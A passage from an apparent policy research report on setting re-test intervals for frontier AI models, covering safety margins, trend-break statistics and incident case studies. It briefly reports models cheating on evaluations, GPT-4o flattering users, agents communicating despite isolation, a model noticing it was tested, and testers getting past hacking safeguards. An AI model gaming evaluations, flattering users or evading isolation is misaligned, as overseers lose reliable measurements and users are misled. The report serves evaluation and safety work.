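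AISI's hacking results rose from 5% to 30% as the token budget grew from 2 million to 50 million, or about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, if attackers doubled their token budgets every quarter and nothing else improved, the score would take about 17 months to reach 50%. Budgets would have to grow about sevenfold each quarter to use up the margin on their own in six months.

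Smaller gains from several sources can add up to the same result. If bigger budgets added 5 points a quarter, better software 4 and fine-tuning 3, the score would rise by 12 points a quarter. It would be only 44% at the six-month test but would pass 50% before new safeguards were ready. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this by making six months of accumulated improvements a reason to test again.

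The token limit used in the first test may matter even more. If the model scored 20% with 2 million tokens per attempt, it would reach 50% with about 95 million at the same rate of gain. Many attackers could afford that on the day of release, so the 30-point margin would never have existed. If the model instead scored 20% with 50 million tokens, an attacker would need about 2.4 billion per attempt to reach 50%.

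### Served models and published weights

A company that serves a model over the internet keeps control of the weights and can watch for dangerous uses, limit how often customers use the model, switch off features or withdraw the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers who monitor and respond in this way may need a smaller safety margin. The Frontier Model Forum lists whether a deployment can be reversed among the factors that affect when to test.

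Nobody can recall published weights, so the original margin has to last as long as anyone might use the model. In the worked example, a gain of 5 points a quarter would use up the 30-point margin in 18 months. A company serving the model could test it again after a year and restrict it in time. If the weights were public, the same test would give a warning but no way to stop people using the model. A late warning could still help others prepare, and Wallace and colleagues recommend investing in technologies that make society more resilient to biological and other threats.

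OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after releasing gpt-oss, so it gave extra weight to how much the model added to what people could already get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model available. While the tests were still under way, two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out and were competitive with it. This made releasing gpt-oss look less significant, although the model was as capable as before. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could together bring open models to a dangerous level.

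Companies that serve their models depend on safeguards, and attackers keep learning how to get past them after testing. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. When it tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on the malicious hacking requests OpenAI supplied. They then used OpenAI's Codex to build software that applied the pattern automatically. OpenAI argues that claiming safeguards resist experts requires testing them against the strongest credible attack on a stated budget. Even that test reflects only the knowledge and resources attackers have at the time. If they later find a new method, a company can update the safeguards on a model it serves, but anyone who has a model's published weights can remove its safeguards.

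### How much a release test can anticipate

The experiments on token limits also support a more optimistic view, because testers willing to pay for the higher limit could have found those gains at release. Testers can also check whether the score is still rising as they raise the limit. If the score has levelled off, they have some evidence that more computation won't help. If it is still rising, OpenAI recommends reporting it as a lower bound. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 includes this caveat from AISI, whose scores were still rising at its limits of 50 million tokens for short hacking tasks and 100 million for network attacks.

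The gpt-oss study simulated determined misuse before release. Its hacking results, compared with a later model's, suggest that a new model can matter much more than better use of an old one. Even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss couldn't complete any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from November 2025, about three months after the study, completed all five at least once in 16 attempts, according to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's comparison doesn't include gpt-oss, so it doesn't show whether newer software would have helped the older model too.

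A model that has stopped improving with one method may still improve with another. On HealthBench, higher token limits added almost nothing, but letting models submit revised answers raised their success rate by 14.2 points. That figure counts each model's best answer, and models often went on to replace a good answer with a worse one. Repeated attempts are more useful to a hacker, who can see whether an exploit worked, than to a patient asking for medical advice, who might not know which answer to trust.

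A release test also cannot include methods that nobody has invented yet. A developer can leave a safety margin for them, but the 2023 estimates are too uncertain, and the models they come from too old, to show how large the margin should be.

### Re-testing old models with current methods

None of these studies followed an unchanged model over time. To do that, testers could keep several models of different ages and run the same private tasks every quarter in three ways:

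- with the original software and token limit
- with current software and the original limit
- with current software and whatever limit attackers can now afford

Scores from the original set-up should stay the same apart from chance, so a lasting change would mean there was a problem with the test. The difference between the first two scores would measure the gain from software, and the difference between the last two the gain from extra computation. For models with published weights, testers would also evaluate a version fine-tuned with the best current methods. They would need to check for cheating and keep the tasks off the internet so that a model with a browser couldn't look up the answers.

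Some evaluators already re-test old models for other reasons. When OpenAI added four network attacks to its tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, it also ran them on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, and both failed all four. Because the attacks were new, these results can't show whether the older models had improved on tasks they were tested on before. METR re-evaluated models after updating its tests, but it changed both the tasks and the software, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the software.

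Testers also need to be sure that the weights are the same. McFadyen and colleagues report that AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and that the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Someone who knew only the model's name might have credited the improvement to better testing.

gpt-oss would be a good model to start with, because its published weights are fixed and OpenAI has already estimated what a determined attacker could add. If the best current methods barely improve on OpenAI's fine-tuned versions, the release test anticipated most of the later gain. If they do much better, developers need wider margins before publishing weights. The study should include newer models as well, because a small gain for gpt-oss wouldn't show that models better able to use extra computation will also gain little.

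## Whether AI progress is regular enough to set re-test dates in advance

Even if nobody finds a better way to use an old model, developers keep building stronger ones. The calculation that turns a safety margin into a re-test date for these models assumes that capability will keep doubling at its past rate. The record can show how often that rate has changed, by how much, and how long people took to notice, though sceptics doubt that anyone can predict when it will change.

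### A break at a known date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test of whether a relationship changed at a given date. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then fits separate lines to the data before and after the date, and compares how closely the points follow them. Let S be the sum of squared distances from the single line, S₁ and S₂ the sums for the separate lines, n the number of observations and k the number of coefficients in each line:

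F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the trend changed. The F statistic divides the improvement per extra coefficient by a measure of the scatter that remains around the two lines. If the trend didn't change, F is usually close to 1.

Suppose an evaluator has scores for 14 models and fits lines with two coefficients, a starting level and a slope. One line leaves a sum of squared errors of 4.0, and two lines leave 2.0. Then F = (2.0 / 2) / (2.0 / 10) = 5.0. This is above the threshold of about 4.1 at the usual 5% level, so the evaluator concludes that the trend changed.

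That threshold is correct only if the evaluator chose the break date without looking at the scores, for example because a new training method appeared then. The test also assumes the models' errors are independent. Successive models from one company share data and methods, so their errors are probably related. This can make a break look more certain than it is.

### Searching for the date

Analysts often don't know the date, so they try every possible one and keep the largest F. As with checking a monitor every day, each extra try adds another chance of a false positive. With 14 models and at least three on each side, there are nine possible dates. If the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37%. The tests overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower but still well above 5%.

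The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how large the largest F tends to be when there is no break, publishing thresholds in 1993 and a corrected table in 2003. For two coefficients, with the first and last 15% of the data excluded as break dates, the 5% threshold is about 5.9. The evaluator's F of 5.0 is below that and only just reaches the 10% threshold. The 14 scores are therefore significant evidence of a break at the 5% level only if the evaluator named the date in advance instead of searching for it.

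Andrews's table is for long series without a time trend, so it is only a rough guide for 14 models with a rising trend. A better method is to simulate many series that have no break, find the largest F in each, and count how often it exceeds the largest F in the real data.

A series can also break more than once. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron (1998) showed how to find the break dates that minimize the total squared error for any given number of breaks. The analyst then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit enough. The search takes little computation because it only needs the fit of each possible segment, and a series of 30 models has at most 465 segments. The main limit is the number of models, since a series of 14 can be fitted with only one break if each segment needs at least five.

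### The speed-up of 2024

The best-documented break in AI progress comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field. Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them. They gave each of 179 models a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

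where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that never took the same test can then share one scale.

Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one break to the leading models' capability scores and estimated the date of the break from the data. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. They also estimated how their scale relates to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. By that conversion, the horizon's doubling time fell from about 6.4 months to 3.3.

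Ho and colleagues flagged an acceleration when the second slope was at least twice the first, without using a significance test. The 2024 break narrowly missed that threshold. In simulations with moderate noise, the rule detected a real doubling of speed within two to three months if all models accelerated. But it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, on average. If a company checked 100 periods, 20 of which contained a real acceleration, and the rule caught all 20, it would also raise about 30 false alarms. Ho and colleagues recommend using the rule to prompt further investigation, and suggest that sequential tests might do better.

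Later work supports the break, but its estimates of the size differ. Epoch AI found that its continuously updated index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best scores had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which OpenAI trained to work through problems step by step. Models without this training had gained 6 points a year.

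Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record for each of four capability measures, then compared how well the curves predicted the next six months. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating. This matters for re-test dates because a single speed-up only requires a shorter interval, while continuous acceleration would eventually make any fixed interval too long.

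The measured pace of AI progress can depend substantially on the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over its whole record and 130.8 days for models since 2023. With its previous set of tasks, the estimate for models since 2023 had been 165.3 days. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth, without any change in the pace of AI development.

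### Two measures of the same research runs

Companies' safety policies treat the ability to automate AI research as dangerous in its own right, and a test of that ability shows a sharper break than the one in 2024. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. It measured how much computation a model needed to match the best human expert on each problem. A model that needed half as much as the expert scored 2.

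A Chow test found a break on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months before that date (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and has doubled every 3.0 months since (1.7 to 5.0). A bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, gave a p-value below 0.001 after allowing for the search for a break.

Jaffe and Sherburn got a different answer from the same runs when they measured only the quality of each model's final result, ignoring how much computation the model had used. That measure doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant break in the trend (p = 0.12). A company worried about how quickly AI could speed up research would have needed to shorten its re-test schedule, but one worried about the best result a model could reach on a fixed budget could have kept its schedule.

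The general index doesn't show a clear break on that date either. Epoch AI's table lists 13 record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. Fitting one line to their scores leaves a residual sum of squares of 14.7, and fitting separate lines before and from 11 December 2025 leaves 10.3. The resulting F statistic is 1.9, well below the threshold of 4.3 for a date chosen in advance. That threshold applies because the date comes from other data. The slope rose from about 12.6 points a year to 16.7, but with only five models after the date, the test could easily miss a real change.

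This matters for companies that re-test after a set amount of general progress. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, research efficiency used to double with every 15.7 points gained on Epoch AI's index, and now doubles with every 4.6. If a company re-tested after every 5-point gain, research efficiency would have grown by about 25% between tests before the break, and more than doubled between tests since then.

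### A break in pretraining loss

The trend has also broken for text prediction, the skill models learn in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers measure the error in these predictions as loss, or as perplexity on a different scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this error and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models in that record for METR. They found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

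A company that had promised to re-test whenever loss fell by 0.011 would have tested every six months at the old rate and about every 26 days at the new one. Whether it needed to test that often depends on how a fall in loss affects dangerous abilities, and the evidence on this is mixed. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so a trigger based on loss alone would have missed one of the largest gains of recent years.

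Loss can also start falling faster without measured capability rising faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December on why Epoch AI's index shows no matching acceleration. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, so gains in prediction don't carry over evenly to tasks.

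The steep fall since the break may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed research and extra computing power at once. gw doesn't claim to know this, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one. If it is right, the steep fall is a period of catching up, and the rate should drop back when the backlog runs out. Thirteen models, only a few of them from after the break, are too few to tell whether the change is temporary.

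### The Mythos jump

Hacking ability jumped far ahead of its trend with a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the linear trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this strong would have been expected around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

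The index mostly measures exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI is less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for such work, and a better-funded search with older models might also have found more flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

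The jump was easy to miss at first because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, and many of the available benchmarks were nearly saturated. Harder tests published later showed the gap. A trend may therefore look smooth on old tests because they are too easy to reveal a jump.

One model can't show whether the trend has become steeper or has shifted upwards once and then continued at its old slope. By July there was a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) said that it and Mythos seemed like a break in the trend. AISI also judged Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that the UK government estimates hacking capabilities double every four months, down from eight.

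A one-off jump of seven months in AI progress means the next test is due seven months earlier, after which the old interval is adequate again. If the trend has become steeper, every later interval has to be shorter too. Until more models are released, a cautious developer has to allow for both possibilities.

### Progress as a series of S-curves

Progress might also slow down. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data fit an S-shaped curve at least as well as steady exponential growth. An S-curve rises faster and faster up to an inflection point and then levels off. In the paper's simplest fit, the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

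That fit has predicted later results poorly. The ceiling of such a curve is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling is no more than about five hours. By spring 2026 the longest measured horizon was 12 hours, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, which adds that the latest measurements are especially noisy. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that change could explain the gap only if it had more than doubled the measured horizon.

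Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. Its inflection points are November 2024 and June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, then flattens. The time horizon is a poor test of that flattening because, according to *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May, readings above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. Other measures show no levelling-off so far, though the five months since July are a short trial. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had the highest research efficiency in TasteVal, and in a December note METR treats Epoch AI's index as still on trend.

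METR's general objection to forecasts of this kind is that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues accept that continued exponential growth is plausible, and say they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts are. They also prove that several S-curves multiplied together can resemble exponential growth until the last of them levels off. On this view, a steady trend depends on new breakthroughs arriving on time, and the trend so far gives no assurance that the next one will.

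Computing power offers a little more warning. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of the computing power used for research and training. If computing power grew half as fast, the horizon would take twice as long to double. Using OpenAI's spending plans, they estimate that models will first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. Their model assumes that computing power, not the number of researchers, limits progress, so it would fail if AI systems started to speed up research enough to overcome that limit.

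A developer who plans for exponential growth and gets a plateau runs some unnecessary tests, which is safer than planning for a plateau and finding out about a dangerous capability too late because growth was exponential. The S-curve argument is therefore a reason to lengthen the interval between tests only after new models have repeatedly fallen below the trend.

### Choosing data after a break

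A developer who thinks the trend has broken has to estimate the new one with few data points from after the break, and the earlier data reflect a rate that no longer applies. M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann (2007) found that the best forecast often still uses some data from before the break. Those data bias the estimate but also reduce its noise, so including a small amount can help more than it harms.

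Suppose an index rose by 1 point a month before a break and rises by 2 points a month after it. Monthly changes vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the developer has four months of new data. If the estimate is a simple average of monthly changes, then

average squared error = (share of months from before the break)² × 1² + 1.5² / (number of months)

| Data used | Average estimate (points a month) | Average squared error |
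|---|---|---|
| 4 new months | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 4 new months and 2 old | 1.67 | 0.49 |
| 4 new months and 12 old | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| 4 new months and 24 old | 1.14 | 0.82 |

Including two months of data from before the break reduces the forecast error slightly, but including two years makes it much worse. The best amount to include depends on the size and date of the break, which the developer also has to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore considered choosing the data window that had forecast best in the past, or averaging the forecasts from several windows.

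A safety team has a reason to use less old data than would minimize squared error. Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but after an acceleration the old data always pull the estimated rate of progress down, so the next test is scheduled too late. In the example, a cautious team would use only the four new months. The standard error is then 0.75, so the upper end of the 95% range is about 3.5 points a month, and the team would plan for that rate until it had more data.

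For TasteVal, if the margin is two doublings and three months of it are reserved for testing and response, the next test is due in three months at the central estimate, seven months at the slow end of the range and less than two weeks at the fast end. The break is well established, but there are too few data after it to set a useful date.

### How much to shorten the interval

The effect of a faster trend on an existing schedule is easy to work out. Let T be the old interval, r the time for testing and response, and s the factor by which progress has sped up. The developer originally had T + r months before capability reached the danger level, and now has that time divided by s:

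new interval = (T + r) / s − r

With r at three months, the accelerations reported so far would have these effects:

| Old interval | 1.4 times as fast (time horizons, 2024) | 1.95 times (combined benchmarks, 2024) | 4.7 times (research efficiency, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 7.0 months | 4.2 months | Test now |
| 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.6 months | Test now |
| 3 months | 1.3 months | A few days | Test now |

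When progress doubles in speed, a six-month schedule has to shrink to about six weeks, and a quarterly schedule leaves no time. Faster testing and response would allow longer intervals. In the first row of the middle column, reducing r from three months to one would lengthen the interval from 4.2 months to 6.2.

These figures assume the developer learns of the break immediately. Outsiders have taken much longer. Ho and colleagues published their analysis more than a year and a half after the break of April 2024. TasteVal came out ten months after the break it found, and METR's analysis of loss came out nine months after. Some delay is unavoidable because detecting a break requires several models from after it. A developer can do this sooner with unreleased models and private data, but a regulator that waits for published evidence will usually adjust its schedule too late.

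METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's index, TasteVal's efficiency measure and OpenAI's loss each show about one break in trend in three to seven years. If a measure breaks at random once every four years on average, the chance of a break is about 12% within six months and 22% within a year. If a company tracks five dangerous abilities with measures that break independently at this rate, the chance of at least one break within six months is 46%. These estimates are crude because people are more likely to publish a series that has broken, and some breaks go unnoticed.

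AI progress has been regular enough to set re-test dates a few months ahead if the margin is large, but not a year ahead. If a developer suspects a break in the trend but can't prove it, it makes sense to treat the break as real for one cycle. The developer calculates a new interval from the fast end of the plausible range of rates of progress and runs the next test then, or immediately if that date has passed. The test measures the remaining margin directly. If the result fits the old trend, the developer can return to the old interval, so a false alarm leads to only one early test. Waiting for significance at the 5% level would be a mistake, because with 14 models a real doubling in the rate of progress can easily fail to reach it.

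### Trends in the dangerous domains

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming, hacking and AI research, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that a computer can't check, because developers can't train models on them as easily. In WeirdML, the one measure in its study that showed no acceleration, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. We have no comparable long record of models' ability to help with biological weapons or to deceive their overseers, so nobody knows whether those abilities grow smoothly.

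Building such a record would take a private set of tasks for each domain, including some too hard for any current model. Evaluators would run every major model, old and new, on these tasks with the same software and budget. The fixed budget matters because some measures, such as the number of flaws found, rise with spending as well as skill. Evaluators would report both the best result and the effort needed to reach it, since the two can follow different trends.

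The number of models matters as much as the quality of the tasks. If the evaluator in the earlier example had 28 models with the same pattern and scatter, the sums of squares would be 8.0 and 4.0, and F would be 12 instead of 5. This is far above the threshold even for a break date found by searching. Evaluators could also use the lower threshold if they wrote down likely break dates in advance, such as the release of the first model trained with a new method.

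If each new model in a domain stayed close to the earlier trend for several years, developers could justify fixed re-test dates for that domain. If all domains departed from their trends at the same time, developers could use a general index to detect the change in domains that are expensive to test. Evidence from hacking and AI research so far suggests that domains depart from their trends at different times, in which case each would need its own trend and its own re-test trigger.

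## Which re-test triggers would have caught known failures, and what re-testing costs

We can compare triggers by checking them against past failures. For several incidents, the company responsible has published what it changed, what its tests had found and when it noticed the problem. From this, we can work out whether each kind of trigger would have prompted a new test, and whether that test would have come in time.

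### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

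OpenAI had tested the update, and its automated evaluations generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Even a few days matter for a product with 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

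The trigger worked, because OpenAI already tested updates like this before releasing them. But the tests didn't check for sycophancy, much as OpenAI released GPT-5.1 without the audit that would have revealed calculator hacking. Running the same tests every day wouldn't have helped, and monitoring users' ratings might not have either, since training had rewarded the model for earning good ones. A useful monitor would have had to grade the answers for sycophancy. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

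### Old instructions in a working product

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people who mention it on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to other code added a set of outdated instructions to the ones Grok normally received. They told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Grok went on to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. xAI noticed the next morning and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

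xAI's statement, *Update on where has @grok been & what happened* (2025), describes the company's usual tests. Staff first evaluate the underlying model, then connect it to Grok's instructions and tools and test the whole system against the range of people who use X. The update didn't touch the model, but it meant that the results for the whole system no longer described the product.

A log of deliberate prompt edits would have missed this change, because nobody had meant to edit the prompt. A better check is to hash the complete set of standing instructions that reaches the model and block any release whose hash differs from the tested one. This takes almost no effort and could have stopped the update before the first bad reply. Monitoring caught the problem only after Grok had posted in public. xAI then re-tested the system with simulations of the posts that had triggered the bad replies.

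### The same model, served badly

Anthropic's failures in August and September 2025 came from the software and hardware that run its models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping bugs. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error much more common. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Two other bugs appeared in late August: one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

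Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't pick up the decline that users were reporting. McAllister gives several reasons: Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware. Complaints rose on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the server change made that day. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs, and dates the routing problem from 5 August to 4 September, or 30 days. These faults made answers worse, but not necessarily unsafe.

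A monitor that pooled all requests would have been slow to detect the misrouting at first. Suppose 10% of normal answers are poor and 20% of misrouted ones are. Misrouting 0.8% of requests then raises the overall rate of poor answers only to 10.08%. By the earlier formula for detection delay, with one false alarm per 10 million answers, the monitor would need about 4.5 million graded answers to detect that rise. It would need about 12,000 at the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted. If the monitor grouped answers by type of server, it would need only about 360 from the misrouted group, and a random sample of 45,000 answers would contain about that many even at the 0.8% rate. Anthropic responded by promising to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

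Something similar happened the next spring to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this after 34 days.
- On 26 March, it released a change with a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It took 15 days to fix.
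- On 16 April, it told the model to write less. Weeks of testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction after four days.

Changes in reasoning effort can affect safety as well as quality. Anthropic said in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests at low effort. The March change lowered effort only to medium, and its effect on compliance with harmful requests is unknown. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

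### Which triggers would have fired

The table's calendar column gives the chance that a quarterly test would have fallen between the start of each failure and its discovery or repair, assuming the test dates were unrelated to the failure.

| Failure | Change-based trigger | Quarterly test | Capability-based trigger | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Fired in time, but the tests didn't cover sycophancy | 3% | No | Yes, if it graded sycophancy |
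| Grok, July 2025 | In time if it checked the instructions reaching the model | Under 1% | No | Yes, after public harm |
| Claude routing, August 2025 | Only if it covered servers and routing | 33% | No | Late, unless it grouped answers by server |
| Claude Code prompt, April 2026 | Fired in time, but the tests were too narrow | 4% | Only for Opus 4.7, released the same day | Perhaps, with enough graded answers |

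Quarterly testing does badly because most of these failures lasted only days. Even in the Claude routing case, a test run before 29 August would probably have found nothing wrong. Change-based triggers do better, but only when they cover everything that affects the product and start a test broad enough to find the problem. A change can also occur inside the test itself. In July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated during an evaluation had been able to communicate.

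The table can't rank the triggers because failures that became public are a biased sample. It includes only failures that users could see, and leaves out those too rare for anyone to notice and those that helped an attacker who kept quiet. It also leaves out bad updates that tests stopped before release, which makes change-based testing look less useful than it is. None of the cases involves a dangerous-capability result, so the capability column shows only that the capability trigger can't detect faults in instructions or software.

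### How long outside testers get

If tests were free and instant, a developer could run all of them after every change. Outside testers, though, often have little time before a release. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists the periods that developers and testers have disclosed. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked it. These are some of the entries since 2025:

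| Model | Tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

All the listed periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU code suggests for most evaluations. The list may not be typical, because many developers don't disclose these periods.

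Anthropic confirms the figure for Opus 4.6. In three working days, AISI tested for one route to harm, sabotage of AI safety research, in a limited number of scenarios. Apollo Research first received a version of the model 12 days before release and found that it often mentioned being tested. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

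More time and money don't guarantee a usable result. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success, and 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) with those runs left out. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores from OpenAI.

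Investigating a failure can also be expensive. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July 2026 incident, and METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models.

### A trial that outlasted its models

The tests closest to real harm are often the slowest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks and no human guidance. Half could use the internet but no AI models, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

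The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions, or nearly 24,000 scheduled hours across all participants. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. People with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

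The results came out on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The finding still describes mid-2025 models, but a developer couldn't use it alone to show that a 2026 model gives beginners little help.

If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is more than three times as many as took part. A repeat trial could save money by reusing the internet-only group's results, which don't depend on the AI models, but only if the new participants and laboratory were comparable to the original ones.

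### The best fixed interval

The right interval between tests depends on how the cost of testing compares with the harm from relying on an expired result. Let c be the cost of one test, λ the chance per month that a valid result expires, and h the monthly harm from relying on an expired result, measured in the same units as c.

Testing every T months costs c/T a month. The chance that the result expires during an interval is about λT. The expiry is about equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so people rely on the expired result for T/2 months on average. The expected harm per interval is therefore λT × h × T/2, and dividing by T gives the harm per month:

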